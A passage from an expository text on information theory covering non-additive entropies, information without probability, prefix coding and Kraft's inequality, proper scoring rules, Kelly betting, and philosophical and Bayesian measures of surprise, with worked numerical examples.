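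Ilić and colleagues acknowledge that physicists have not fully accepted this use. One objection is that the product term makes the total entropy of two independent boxes of gas differ from the sum of their separate entropies. The reply is that the theory is for systems whose parts are not independent. Normally the number of possible states W grows exponentially with the number of particles N, so log W grows in proportion to N. If correlations limit W to N², log W grows far more slowly. The entropy of degree 1/2, which is 2(√W − 1) with the constant that physicists use, then equals 2(N − 1) and grows almost in proportion to N. The reply is sound for such systems, but it gives no reason to use the measure for unrelated events.

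Another objection concerns the practice of choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts. Suppose we know only that each of two faults has probability 0.2. Maximising Shannon's entropy makes them independent, so both occur with probability 0.04. Maximising the entropy of degree 2 gives probability 0 to both occurring together, although nothing we know links them. Csiszár describes a requirement called product consistency, which excludes such invented links and leads to Shannon's entropy. Independence may be a poor default for a system known to be strongly correlated, but the degree-2 result always makes these two faults less likely to occur together than independence would, and a real correlation could just as well make them more likely to. The additive Rényi entropy of order 2 has its maximum at the same distribution, so giving up additivity is not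 the cause of the problem.

The axioms also do not fix the degree α, and Ilić and colleagues list dozens of further entropies with one or more adjustable constants. Csiszár would judge any of them by the theorems that give it a practical meaning. He knows of only one case, Havrda and Charvát's, in which axioms led directly to a new measure of practical interest.

### Information without probability

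Some mathematicians questioned the more basic assumption that information must be defined in terms of probability. *Information without probability* (Ingarden and Urbanik, 1962) treats information as the basic quantity, from which probability can be derived. *Simplified axioms for information without probability* (Ingarden, 1965) uses fewer assumptions. Joseph Kampé de Fériet and Bruno Forte began a related programme in 1967.

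An information measure J can assign a number directly to each event, without first defining a probability. Vivona and Divari (2005), in *A Collector for Information Without Probability in a Fuzzy Setting*, restate the basic requirements that the certain event has J = 0, the impossible event has infinite J, and an event that implies another carries at least as much information as the other. Forte (1969), in *Measures of information*, adds that J is additive for events that the user has declared independent in advance, though the user may declare none.

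These requirements allow measures that do not depend on probability. If an event is that a point lies in a certain region, J can be 1 divided by the region's diameter. Narrowing a ship's position from a region 10 kilometres across to one 1 kilometre across then raises J from 0.1 to 1. If an event is a set of possibilities, J can be 1 divided by their number.

For some measures, the information in "B or C", where B and C exclude each other, depends only on J(B) and J(C). Forte calls the rule F that combines these two values a composition law. The counting measure has a composition law. For example, disjoint sets of 2 and 3 possibilities carry information 1/2 and 1/3, and their union carries 1/5. The diameter measure does not have one, because the diameter of two regions together also depends on how far apart they are.

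A composition law must fit with additivity. Suppose A is independent of B, of C and of "B or C". We can calculate the information in "A and (B or C)" in two ways, which must agree:

J(A) + F(J(B), J(C)) = F(J(A) + J(B), J(A) + J(C))

If all three events carry 1, the counting law gives 1.5 on the left and 1 on the right. It therefore cannot be combined with additivity over such events. The following law, which Forte names after Shannon, passes the test:

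F(x, y) = −log₂(2^(−x) + 2^(−y))

Under this law, 2^(−J) is 1 for the certain event and 0 for the impossible one, and its values add for mutually exclusive events. It is therefore a probability, and J is the corresponding self-information.

Many other laws reduce to Shannon's. Suppose a continuous decreasing function θ turns F into addition, so that θ(F(y, z)) = θ(y) + θ(z), and suppose there are enough independent events for the condition above to hold at all values. Then, for any fixed x, θ(x + y) is an additive function of θ(y) and so, by Cauchy's equation again, a multiple of it. θ is therefore exponential, and the law is Shannon's apart from the unit.

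This argument does not cover the minimum, F(x, y) = min(x, y), because no θ turns it into addition. Vivona and Divari study measures of this type. Suppose a doctor scores the possible diagnoses by how unexpected they are, with 0 for a cold, 2 for flu and 7 for a rare fever. "Flu or the fever" then scores 2, the same as flu alone. The scores for two unrelated patients can still be added, giving 9 for flu in one and the fever in the other. This additivity does not depend on probabilities or their logarithms. The earlier proof does not apply, because it assumed that information depends on probability.

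Later work in the programme covers several observers, each with their own scale. For Shannon's law, Aczél, Forte and Ng found that the combined measure averages the observers' implied probabilities, weighted by each observer's reliability. If two equally reliable observers assign 1 bit and 3 bits, their implied probabilities are 1/2 and 1/8, which average to 5/16, or 1.68 bits. According to a review of *Information and probability*, consistency generally requires that an observer's reliability not depend on the event.

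### Gains and losses

A probability-based measure that is not additive over independent events can have a maximum value and count overlapping content only once. This suits a detective who has 64 equally likely suspects and wants to know how many each clue eliminates. If two independent clues each fit half the suspects, the first eliminates 32 and the second eliminates only 16 more. The content measure reflects this difference, while self-information assigns each clue 1 bit because each halves the list.

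Without additivity, information no longer accumulates at a stable rate. On the content scale, a message of 50 independent coin tosses and one of 100 both score almost exactly 1, so the scale is useless for Hartley's purpose of comparing telegraph systems. On both the content and the odds scales, the amount a new fact adds depends on the facts already known, even those that have no bearing on it.

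Every measure in the family rises with self-information, so they all rank single events in the same order, and anyone who knows c can convert one into the other. Their averages, however, can rank tests differently. Suppose an engineer can run one of two tests. The first gives one of two equally likely answers. The second finds nothing three times in four, and otherwise identifies one of 64 equally likely faults. Average content is higher for the first test (0.50 against 0.44), but average self-information is higher for the second (2.31 bits against 1).

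## Deriving the logarithm from codes, forecasts and bets

One can derive a measure of information from a practical task instead of from a list of properties it ought to have. The measure then has an operational meaning, which Shannon thought justified his definitions better than axioms could. Three very different tasks lead to −log p: sending messages in few digits, rewarding honest forecasts, and making money grow through repeated bets. Additivity is implicit in the coding task, absent from the forecasting task, and present in the betting task because wealth multiplies.

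### Prefix codes and Kraft's inequality

Suppose a source produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and a sender must transmit them as binary digits. Two digits per letter are enough, but A is so common that giving it a shorter codeword saves digits overall, even if C and D then need longer ones. Shannon uses the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111.

No codeword on this list is the beginning of another. A code with this property is called a prefix code, and the receiver can decode it without gaps between codewords. The string 0110100 can only mean ACBA. If D had the codeword 11 instead, 110 could mean either C or DA.

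Short codewords use up room. Imagine producing a long string of digits by tossing a coin. The string begins with a particular codeword of length l with probability 2^(−l), so half of all strings begin with 0 and a quarter begin with 10. In a prefix code no string can begin with two different codewords, so these probabilities add up to at most 1:

2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … + 2^(−lₙ) ≤ 1

This is Kraft's inequality, named after L. G. Kraft, a member of Fano's laboratory at MIT. For Shannon's code the sum is exactly 1, so no fifth codeword can be added.

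Conversely, for any lengths that satisfy the inequality, we can build a prefix code by assigning codewords from shortest to longest, each time choosing a string that doesn't begin with an earlier codeword. Such a string always exists because the earlier codewords rule out only some of the strings of the required length. Brockway McMillan proved in 1956 that every code whose messages can be decoded in only one way obeys the same inequality, so giving up the prefix property would not allow shorter codewords.

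To find the best lengths, let qᵢ = 2^(−lᵢ), so that lᵢ = log₂(1/qᵢ). Kraft's inequality now requires the q's to add up to at most 1. For any positive x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = qᵢ/pᵢ, multiplying by pᵢ and summing over the letters (which the symbol Σ denotes) gives

Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ ≤ 0

and therefore

Σ pᵢ log₂(1/qᵢ) ≥ Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

The left side is the average codeword length and the right side is the entropy, so no code can have an average length below the entropy. A code reaches that limit only if qᵢ = pᵢ for every letter, which means the length of each codeword is the self-information of its letter, lᵢ = −log₂ pᵢ.

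In the example these lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3, and the average is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 digits. Shannon finds the codewords by adding up the probabilities of all earlier letters and writing the total in binary, to as many places as the letter's self-information requires:

| Letter | Probability | Total for earlier letters | Total in binary | Codeword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
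| A | 1/2 | 0 | 0.000 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.100 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3/4 | 0.110 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 7/8 | 0.111 | 111 |

The digits 0 and 1 are equally frequent in the coded text. If we translate each pair of digits back into one of the four letters, the new text is seven-eighths as long as the original.

A code built for the wrong probabilities wastes digits. If the four letters are in fact equally likely, Shannon's code averages 2.25 digits when 2 would be enough. Fano gives the general formula for the average, −Σ pᵢ log₂ p′ᵢ, where pᵢ are the true probabilities and p′ᵢ are the ones the designer assumed. The excess over the entropy, Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/p′ᵢ), is the relative entropy between the two sets of probabilities.

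### Where additivity enters the coding argument

When Fano defines the bit, he explicitly assumes additivity by postulating that N independent choices between two equally likely options make N units of information. The argument from Kraft's inequality has no such postulate, but additivity still enters because the argument measures a message by its length in digits, and the lengths of successive codewords add.

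To get an ideal length of exactly −log₂ p, we need a cost that adds up digit by digit, as it does for most senders. Suppose instead that each extra digit doubles the cost, so that a codeword of length l costs 2^l. Minimising the average cost under Kraft's inequality then makes 2^(−l) proportional to the square root of p. For the four letters, the ideal length becomes half the letter's self-information plus 0.94 digits. The 0.94 depends on the whole list of probabilities, so the length no longer depends on the letter's own probability alone. It still contains a logarithm because the number of available strings still doubles with each digit. The lowest average cost is 2 to the power of the Rényi entropy of order 1/2.

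### Fractions of a digit

A codeword has a whole number of digits, but self-information usually isn't a whole number. Suppose 99 in 100 items pass a factory test. A pass carries 0.0145 bits and a failure carries 6.64 bits, but if the sender codes each result separately, a pass still needs a whole digit, and a failure also gets one. The average is therefore 1 digit per result, about twelve times the entropy of 0.081 bits.

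The remedy is to code several results together. For two results, the sender can use 0 for two passes, 10 and 110 for the two mixed pairs, and 111 for two failures. This takes 1.03 digits per pair on average, or about 0.51 per result. In general, rounding each self-information up to a whole number gives codeword lengths that satisfy Kraft's inequality and exceed the self-information by less than one digit. If each codeword covers a block of n results, the excess is less than 1/n digits per result. With blocks of 100, the average is at most 0.091 digits per result.

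The average number of digits per outcome does not always fall as blocks get longer. For a source with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, Fano's method uses 0.905 digits per outcome with blocks of two, 0.909 with blocks of three, and 0.895 with blocks of four, and the limit is about 0.88. Fano thanks Kraft for pointing this out.

For very rare symbols, Shannon suggests marking each one with a special sequence and then stating how many common symbols follow it. Solomon Golomb published a neater version of this idea in 1966. For the factory, the single digit 0 reports 69 passes in a row. Such a run has a probability of 0.99⁶⁹, almost exactly 1/2, so one digit is the right length, and each pass in the run takes up 1/69 of a digit, or 0.0145. If a failure comes sooner, the codeword starts with 1, and six or seven more digits give the number of passes before the failure. This code averages 0.0811 digits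 per result, compared with an entropy of 0.0808.

### Typical sequences

Block coding works so well because nearly all the probability belongs to sequences that are about equally likely. In a long sequence of N independent symbols, symbol i will probably appear about pᵢN times. The probability of the sequence is therefore roughly

p₁^(p₁N) × p₂^(p₂N) × … × pₙ^(pₙN) = 2^(−NH)

where H is the entropy of one symbol. This explains Shannon's result that nearly all long messages have a self-information close to H per symbol. The margin of error can be as small as we like, provided N is large enough.

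A thousand factory tests produce about ten failures on average. Any sequence with exactly ten has a self-information of 80.8 bits, which is 1,000 times the entropy of a single test. The most probable sequence has no failures and a self-information of only 14.5 bits, but it isn't typical, since it occurs only about once in 23,000 batches. A thousand results is still a short sequence for this source, so the total often differs from 80.8 bits by 20 or more. In a million tests, the total is usually within 2 per cent of 80,800 bits.

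Since the typical sequences each have a probability near 2^(−NH) and together account for almost all the probability, there are roughly 2^(NH) of them. A sender can number them with about NH binary digits and send any other sequence as a special signal followed by a longer codeword. Shannon used this scheme in one of his two proofs that a code can approach the entropy. He also proved that the number of sequences needed to cover half the probability grows at the same exponential rate as the number needed to cover 99 per cent of it.

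The probabilities of successive symbols multiply, and the exponent in 2^(−NH) measures how fast their product shrinks. The statement about this probability requires no assumption about how information adds.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster states probabilities before the outcome is known, as a sender does implicitly by choosing a code. For example, a forecaster might give probabilities for sun, cloud and rain, and an employer might then score the forecast against the weather that follows. The score is proper if "honesty is the best policy", in the words of *Proper local scoring rules* (2011), meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true probabilities.

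The simplest score fails this test. Suppose the employer pays one dollar times the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual weather. A forecaster who believes the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 expects 38 cents from an honest forecast (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), but 50 cents from announcing that sun is certain. A penalty of 1 − q, the content measure from the previous section, rewards exaggeration in the same way.

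A score is local if it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. It then has the form f(q), where higher is better. With three or more outcomes, the only smooth scores that are both proper and local have the form

f(q) = c log q + b

where c is positive.

To prove this, suppose the forecaster's true probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, and she considers moving a tiny amount ε from cloud to sun. Writing f′ for the slope of f, her expected score changes by about

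ε × (p₁ f′(p₁) − p₂ f′(p₂))

If the bracket were positive, the shift would pay, and if it were negative, the opposite shift would pay. A proper score must therefore make it zero:

p₁ f′(p₁) = p₂ f′(p₂)

The third outcome can have whatever probability remains, so this equation holds for any two positive probabilities that add up to less than 1. If two probabilities are too large for this, such as 0.7 and 0.8, we can compare each with 0.1. The product p f′(p) therefore has the same value c at every probability. This means f has slope c/p, so f(p) is c ln p plus a constant.

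The converse follows from the inequality for codes. Since Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ is largest when the q's equal the p's, the logarithmic score is proper for any positive c. With b = 0 and a change of sign, the score is a penalty equal to the self-information of the outcome under the stated probabilities.

The constant b may also differ between outcomes, as *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) notes. An employer could add a bonus on rainy days without tempting the forecaster to lie, because her forecast doesn't affect the weather.

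Smoothness is only a convenience. Csiszár states the theorem without it, and one can see why by letting the forecaster swap two of her probabilities. If p₁ is greater than p₂, honesty requires

p₁ f(p₁) + p₂ f(p₂) ≥ p₁ f(p₂) + p₂ f(p₁)

which simplifies to f(p₁) ≥ f(p₂). Propriety thus implies by itself that a higher probability for the actual outcome never scores worse, at least for two probabilities on the same list. Comparing small shifts extends this to the whole range and then rules out jumps and corners. The axiomatic proof had to get the same help from a regularity condition.

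The penalty turns out to be a logarithm, so it is additive for independent events, even though the derivation assumes nothing about such events.

### Why two outcomes are not enough

If the only possible outcomes are rain and no rain, the probability of one determines the probability of the other. Every score is then local, and locality excludes nothing. The quadratic score, also known as the Brier score, is an example. Its penalty, up to a constant factor, is (1 − q)², where q is the probability given to whatever happened. A forecaster who believes that rain has probability p and states q expects a penalty of

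p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The slope of this expression with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the penalty is lowest at q = p. The score is therefore proper, although it is not logarithmic. The proof fails because there is no third outcome. Shifting probability between the two outcomes shows only that p f′(p) has the same value at p and at 1 − p. For the quadratic score, p f′(p) equals 2p(1 − p), which has that symmetry but is not constant.

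With three outcomes, the penalty (1 − q)² is no longer proper on its own. A forecaster who believes 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 does best by stating 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7, which overstates her confidence in the favourite. The full quadratic score is proper because it adds the squares of the probabilities given to the outcomes that did not occur, but this also means it is no longer local.

### History of the theorem

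*Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) traces the logarithmic score to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1952. It lists a 1956 paper by John McCarthy among the general descriptions of proper scores. In 1966, János Aczél and Johann Pfanzagl proved that the logarithmic score is the only local proper score among those with a well-defined slope. According to Csiszár, the 1975 book by Aczél and Daróczy credits P. Fischer with the first fully general published proof.

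Later papers, including *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011), usually cite Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979), although Fischer's proof was already in print. Bernardo had a different aim. A scientist planning an experiment seldom knows how useful the results will be, and may maximise the expected information instead. Bernardo showed that this policy is a special case of maximising expected utility, given a reasonable constraint on the utility function.

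### Should a score be local?

*Proper local scoring rules* points out that almost any decision problem generates a proper score, so there are many. For example, a farmer who covers the crops whenever the chance of frost exceeds 10 per cent could score a forecast by the money it saves. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, take the same approach to information. They call a measure valid if it matches the value of news in some decision problem, and they describe all the valid measures. Because so many scores are proper, it is mainly the requirement of locality that singles out the logarithm.

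There are good reasons not to require a score to be local. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) observes that a local score ignores the probabilities of events that could have happened but did not. Suppose two forecasters each give a probability of 0.2 to a temperature of 20 degrees, and the temperature turns out to be 20. One spread the remaining probability over 19 and 21 degrees, and the other over 0 and 40. The logarithmic score gives both a penalty of 2.32 bits, although the first forecast would have been more useful to someone choosing a coat.

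The logarithmic score also relies on the stated probabilities adding up to 1. Someone free to assign probability 1 to every outcome would never be penalized. For this reason, *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy* (2020), a blog post on the philosophy of belief, objects that the score is strictly proper only in a weak sense. The post also criticizes the quadratic measure because, under the post's method of revising beliefs, that measure does not lead to the usual conditional probabilities.

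Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, defends locality by arguing that non-local scores can give "unfortunate" evaluations. Suppose one forecast gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, another gives them 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225, and the first outcome occurs. The full quadratic penalty is 0.32 for the first forecast and 0.30 for the second, so the second scores better even though it gave the actual outcome a lower probability. Du adds that the logarithmic score can be read directly in bits and ranks forecasts the same way when the forecast quantity is re-expressed on another smooth scale. He recommends that evaluations always include the logarithmic score, possibly alongside others.

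A non-local score can reward near misses, which matter for ranking weather forecasters but much less for measuring how much information the actual event carried. For the second purpose, locality amounts to the axiom that information depends on probability alone, so anyone who accepts the axiom has little reason to object to locality.

Other scores also count as local under a slightly looser definition. *Minimum scoring rule inference* describes scores for continuous quantities that depend on the forecast density at the outcome and in its immediate neighbourhood. Some of these can be calculated without scaling the density so that its total is 1, which is convenient when that total is hard to calculate.

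### Betting with a private wire

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, asked what Shannon's quantities mean when no coding is involved. He imagined a gambler who learns the results of baseball games over a private wire in time to bet on them at even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler should bet everything he has on each game, doubling his money every time.

Now suppose the wire is right only 60 per cent of the time. Staking everything still maximises the gambler's expected wealth, which after 20 games is 38 times his starting sum. But he has anything left only if the wire was right all 20 times, and the chance of that is about 1 in 27,000. If he instead stakes a fraction ℓ of his wealth each time, then after W wins and L losses his wealth has been multiplied by

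(1 + ℓ)^W × (1 − ℓ)^L

The logarithm of this product is a sum with one term per game. By the law of large numbers, its average per game approaches

0.6 log₂(1 + ℓ) + 0.4 log₂(1 − ℓ)

The numbers (1 + ℓ)/2 and (1 − ℓ)/2 add up to 1, so the inequality for codes applies again. The growth rate is highest when they equal 0.6 and 0.4, which makes ℓ = 0.2. The gambler's wealth then grows by 0.029 bits per game and doubles about every 34 games. This growth rate equals the rate at which the wire transmits information by Shannon's definition, which is 1 bit minus the 0.971 bits of uncertainty that remain after each signal.

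Horse races make the connection with self-information more direct. Suppose three horses have winning probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a bookmaker who considers them equal pays 3 dollars for every dollar on the winner. A gambler who divides all his money among the horses in proportion to their true probabilities does as follows:

| Winner | Stake | Wealth multiplied by | Change in log₂ of wealth |
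|---|---|---|---|
| First horse | 1/2 | 1.5 | +0.585 |
| Second horse | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Third horse | 1/6 | 0.5 | −1 |

Each change is the self-information of the result under the bookmaker's probabilities (log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits) minus its self-information under the gambler's stakes. The changes average 0.126 bits per race, which is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the bookmaker's.

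The stakes behave like a forecast under the logarithmic score, so the gambler does best by matching them to the probabilities. The odds only add a term that he can't influence, so, as Kelly remarks, he ignores them when placing his bets.

This holds only if the bookmaker keeps no share of the bets. If the payout on each horse falls from 3 dollars to 2.70, the gambler following Kelly's procedure holds back 64 per cent of his wealth, stakes 26 per cent on the first horse and 10 per cent on the second, and bets nothing on the third. The second bet loses 10 cents per dollar on average, but it can pay off when the first bet loses, and it raises the growth rate from 0.050 to 0.060 bits per race. Kelly concedes that the formulas for this case relate less directly to information.

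### Where additivity enters the betting argument

The logarithm appears in Kelly's analysis because the gambler reinvests. Each bet then multiplies the gambler's wealth by some factor, so the logarithms of these factors add, and the law of large numbers applies to their sum. Kelly writes that his reason for using the logarithm has "nothing to do with the value function" that the gambler attaches to money.

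Kelly also considers a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His gains add up rather than multiply, so he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. In the original three-horse race, that means backing the first horse every week, for an average return of 1.50 dollars. The probabilities are the same as before, but the quantity he maximizes no longer contains a logarithm.

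### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that nobody has to maximise the logarithm of wealth. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) lists four of Samuelson's objections. He accepts the central one, that Kelly's rule maximises expected utility only for people whose utility is logarithmic.

If the gambler whose wire is right 60 per cent of the time values wealth by its square root, he does best by staking 38 per cent of it each time instead of Kelly's 20. If he values it by −1/w, where w is his wealth, he should stake about 10 per cent. These stakes are the same for one game and for a million, because the expected utility of a series of independent games is a product with one factor per game. In either case, a longer horizon therefore gives him no reason to adopt Kelly's stake.

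Samuelson also objected that a long run of favourable bets can still end badly. Ziemba agrees and gives a simulation of 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14 per cent. Starting from 1,000 dollars, the Kelly bettor finished with more than 100,000 dollars in 166 of 1,000 trials, but 130 trials ended without a profit, and the worst ended with 18 dollars. Betting half as much reduced the unprofitable trials to 46, but only one trial passed 100,000 dollars.

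Kelly's defenders reply that his result concerns growth, not the gambler's preferences. In a game that never ends, a gambler who bets Kelly's fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of a gambler who bets any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead. Ziemba quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who considers it fair to say that such an investor does better "in the long run" but adds that this need not guide someone with a finite life and bills to pay. Kelly acknowledged that if play stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke or rich.

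*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* extends the reply. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people value money by its logarithm, to explain why nobody pays a fortune to play a game with infinite expected winnings. According to the paper, he had inadvertently replaced an average over many possible outcomes with the rate at which one person's wealth grows over time. This explains why the logarithm is natural for repeated investment, but it doesn't refute Samuelson, since a person can know a strategy's growth rate and still prefer a different strategy.

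Self-information needs fewer assumptions than Kelly's advice, because the growth rate is an average of logarithms whichever stake the gambler prefers. With square-root preferences he stakes 38 per cent of his money, and his growth rate is 0.0015 bits per game instead of the 0.029 he would get from Kelly's stake.

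## Improbable outcomes that are not surprising

The probability of getting 20 heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin is 1 in 1,048,576, so that result carries 20 bits of self-information. Every other particular sequence of 20 tosses has the same probability and so also carries 20 bits, including HTTHTHHTTTHHTHTHHTTH, which the philosopher Marc Lange (2008) offered as an example to a reader of the website AskPhilosophers. Yet most people would be astonished only by the 20 heads. Self-information can't explain this difference because it depends on probability alone. Either one of these reactions is a mistake, or surprise depends on something besides the probability of the outcome.

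### Weaver's surprise index

In 1948, the year of Shannon's paper, the mathematician Warren Weaver argued that improbable events are not always interesting. Bunescu and Uduehi (2022) retell his example of a bridge hand in *Distribution-Based Measures of Surprise for Creative Language*. There are more than 635 billion possible 13-card hands, all equally likely, so any hand carries about 39 bits. But the deal has to produce one of them, and an ordinary hand surprises nobody. Weaver concluded that an outcome is surprising when its probability is small compared with the probabilities of the alternatives.

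His surprise index divides the average probability by the probability p of the outcome that occurred:

surprise index = (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)/p

The squares appear because the average weights each probability by itself. Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, uses the example of how many legs a randomly chosen person has. Two legs is so common that its index is about 1, while any other number has a very high index. In the factory where 99 in 100 items pass, a failure has an index of 0.9802/0.01, or about 98.

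When n outcomes are equally likely, the average probability and the probability of each outcome are both 1/n, so the index is always 1. This seems right for an ordinary bridge hand and for the mixed sequence of tosses, but 20 heads also has an index of 1.

Later versions of the index have the same limitation. In 1956, Good took its logarithm, which equals the outcome's self-information minus the Rényi entropy of order 2. He also proposed a version that subtracts Shannon's entropy, which is the average self-information. With this version, a factory failure scores 6.64 − 0.08 = 6.56 bits, and each coin sequence scores 20 − 20 = 0. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, describe a measure that subtracts the self-information of the most probable outcome. It gives every throw a score of zero on a dartboard where every spot is equally likely.

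*The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) uses complete ignorance as a benchmark to distinguish readers who have no idea how a story will end from readers whom the story has misled. With four suspects, a reader who considers them equally likely gets 2 bits from learning who did it, while a reader who gave the culprit only a 5 per cent chance gets 4.32 bits. For someone who believes the coin is fair, both sequences of tosses carry 20 bits, the same as under complete ignorance.

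A measure that uses only an outcome's probability and the list of all the probabilities cannot distinguish 20 heads from the mixed sequence, because these are the same for both sequences.

### Rival hypotheses

In 1982, the philosopher Paul Horwich proposed that a surprising event must also cast doubt on the beliefs that made it seem improbable. Twenty heads, unlike the mixed sequence, suggest that the coin may not be fair.

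Suppose an observer thinks there is one chance in a million that the coin has two heads, and otherwise believes it is fair. A two-headed coin is certain to give 20 heads, so the total probability of 20 heads is

0.000001 × 1 + 0.999999 × 1/1,048,576 ≈ 0.00000195

The two-headed coin contributes 0.000001 of this total, so the probability that the coin is two-headed rises from one in a million to 0.000001/0.00000195, or about 0.51. The mixed sequence contains tails, which rules out a two-headed coin and makes the observer slightly more confident that the coin is fair.

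Dan Baras's *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?* separates two conditions that Horwich's wording combines. The first is that a background belief loses much of its probability, and the second is that some rival hypothesis makes the event highly probable. Twenty heads meet both conditions, but an event can meet just one. If an event of probability 0.001 lowers a belief's probability from 0.9 to 0.5, it meets the first condition, but its probability when the belief is false is only 0.005, so the belief's falsehood hardly explains it. An event may meet only the second condition if a rival with a prior probability of 0.001 gives it a probability of 0.9. If the event's overall probability is 0.01, it raises the rival's probability to only 0.09, so the background belief survives.

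Almost any event has some rival hypothesis that would explain it. Baras imagines a magician who controls a die and favours one sequence of rolls. Similarly, a magician who favoured the mixed coin sequence would explain that sequence. Prior probabilities remove most of this difficulty. Suppose there is one chance in a million that a magician controls the coin, and that such a magician is equally likely to favour any of the 1,048,576 sequences. Observing the mixed sequence raises the probability of a magician who favours exactly that sequence from about one in a trillion to one in a million, but the probability that any magician controls the coin stays at one in a million.

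Lange makes a similar point about a lottery with 10,000 tickets. If ticket 1729 wins and nobody had reason to suspect fraud in its favour, the win is hardly evidence of fraud. But if the organiser owned the ticket and the prior probability that they fixed the draw for it was 1/1000, the win raises that probability to 0.91.

Baras objects that if only reasonably plausible rival hypotheses count, ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to justify looking for an explanation, and surprise gives no independent reason to look for one. This is a serious problem for philosophers who argue from surprise itself, such as those who infer that many universes exist because it is surprising that ours permits life. It matters much less to someone who only wants to know which improbable events are surprising.

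George Schlesinger, and David Harker in *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012), raise a more direct objection. If conclusive tests had already shown that the coin was fair, 20 heads would cast no doubt on that belief, yet they would still be surprising, perhaps even more so. Baras answers that the feeling of surprise would remain, but there would be no reason to look for a cause other than chance. This saves Horwich's idea only as an account of what needs explaining, not of the feeling. Martin Smith argues instead, in *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising* (2017), that there is nothing surprising about the run of heads in Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead*.

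In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, Baras and Na'aman hold that surprise is fitting when a fact is both unexpected and significant to the person who learns it. The significance can be personal, moral, epistemic or aesthetic. A couple's lottery win is surprising to their friends but not to strangers, although both groups had equally little reason to expect it. Repeated heads from a coin we know is fair are surprising because of their pattern, which Baras and Na'aman count as an aesthetic quality.

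They also say a fact can be surprising without being improbable. In the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, …, each number after the first two is the sum of the previous two. The sum 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0002 + 0.00003 + 0.000005 + 0.0000008 + …, built from these numbers, is exactly 1/89. Few people expect this result, although it has zero self-information, like any mathematical truth.

### Bayesian surprise

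Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi made the change in an observer's beliefs into a measure. Let P(M) be the probability of a hypothesis M before the observer sees the data D, and P(M | D) its probability afterwards. The Bayesian surprise is the relative entropy between the two sets of probabilities:

Σ P(M | D) log₂ (P(M | D)/P(M))

The sum covers all the hypotheses. According to *Novelty or Surprise?*, Itti and Baldi call the unit of surprise the "wow". One wow corresponds to a twofold change in the probability of a single hypothesis.

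In the coin example, 20 heads raise the probability of a two-headed coin by a factor of about 512,000, to 0.512, and lower that of a fair coin from almost 1 to 0.488. The Bayesian surprise is

0.512 × log₂ 512,000 + 0.488 × log₂ 0.488 ≈ 9.7 − 0.5 = 9.2 bits

The mixed sequence rules out a two-headed coin, which the observer already thought very unlikely, so the Bayesian surprise is only 0.0000014 bits. The small chance of a two-headed coin also makes 20 heads more probable, so this astonishing result now has less self-information than the mixed sequence, 18.97 bits compared with 20.

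*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* shows that self-information equals Bayesian surprise plus a remainder, which is the observation's self-information under each hypothesis, averaged using the revised probabilities as weights. For 20 heads, the remainder is 0.512 × 0 + 0.488 × 20 = 9.76 bits, because the result is certain with a two-headed coin and carries 20 bits with a fair one. Adding the 9.20 bits of Bayesian surprise gives a self-information of 18.97 bits, using unrounded values. For the mixed sequence, the remainder is practically all of the 20 bits.

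*Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* describes Itti and Baldi's example of television static. Viewers who expected a programme are surprised when static appears. Every later frame is another random pattern of dots with enormous self-information, but it barely changes what viewers believe about the broadcast, so the Bayesian surprise soon fades.

The result depends heavily on the prior probability of the rival:

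| Prior for a two-headed coin | Probability after 20 heads | Self-information (bits) | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.999999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.999 | 9.96 | 9.95 |
| 1/100,000 | 0.91 | 16.48 | 14.74 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.51 | 18.97 | 9.20 |
| 1/1,000,000,000 | 0.001 | 20.00 | 0.02 |

Bayesian surprise is low if the observer already expected a trick coin, or if the observer thought a trick coin so unlikely that 20 heads cannot make it plausible. If the prior probability of a trick coin is zero, the Bayesian surprise is also zero. This is a numerical version of Schlesinger and Harker's objection.

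Bayesian surprise also depends on the choice of hypotheses. If the hypotheses are the possible sequences themselves, seeing a sequence raises its probability from 1/1,048,576 to 1, and the Bayesian surprise is 20 bits whichever sequence occurs. Self-information is therefore the Bayesian surprise when the hypotheses are the possible outcomes.

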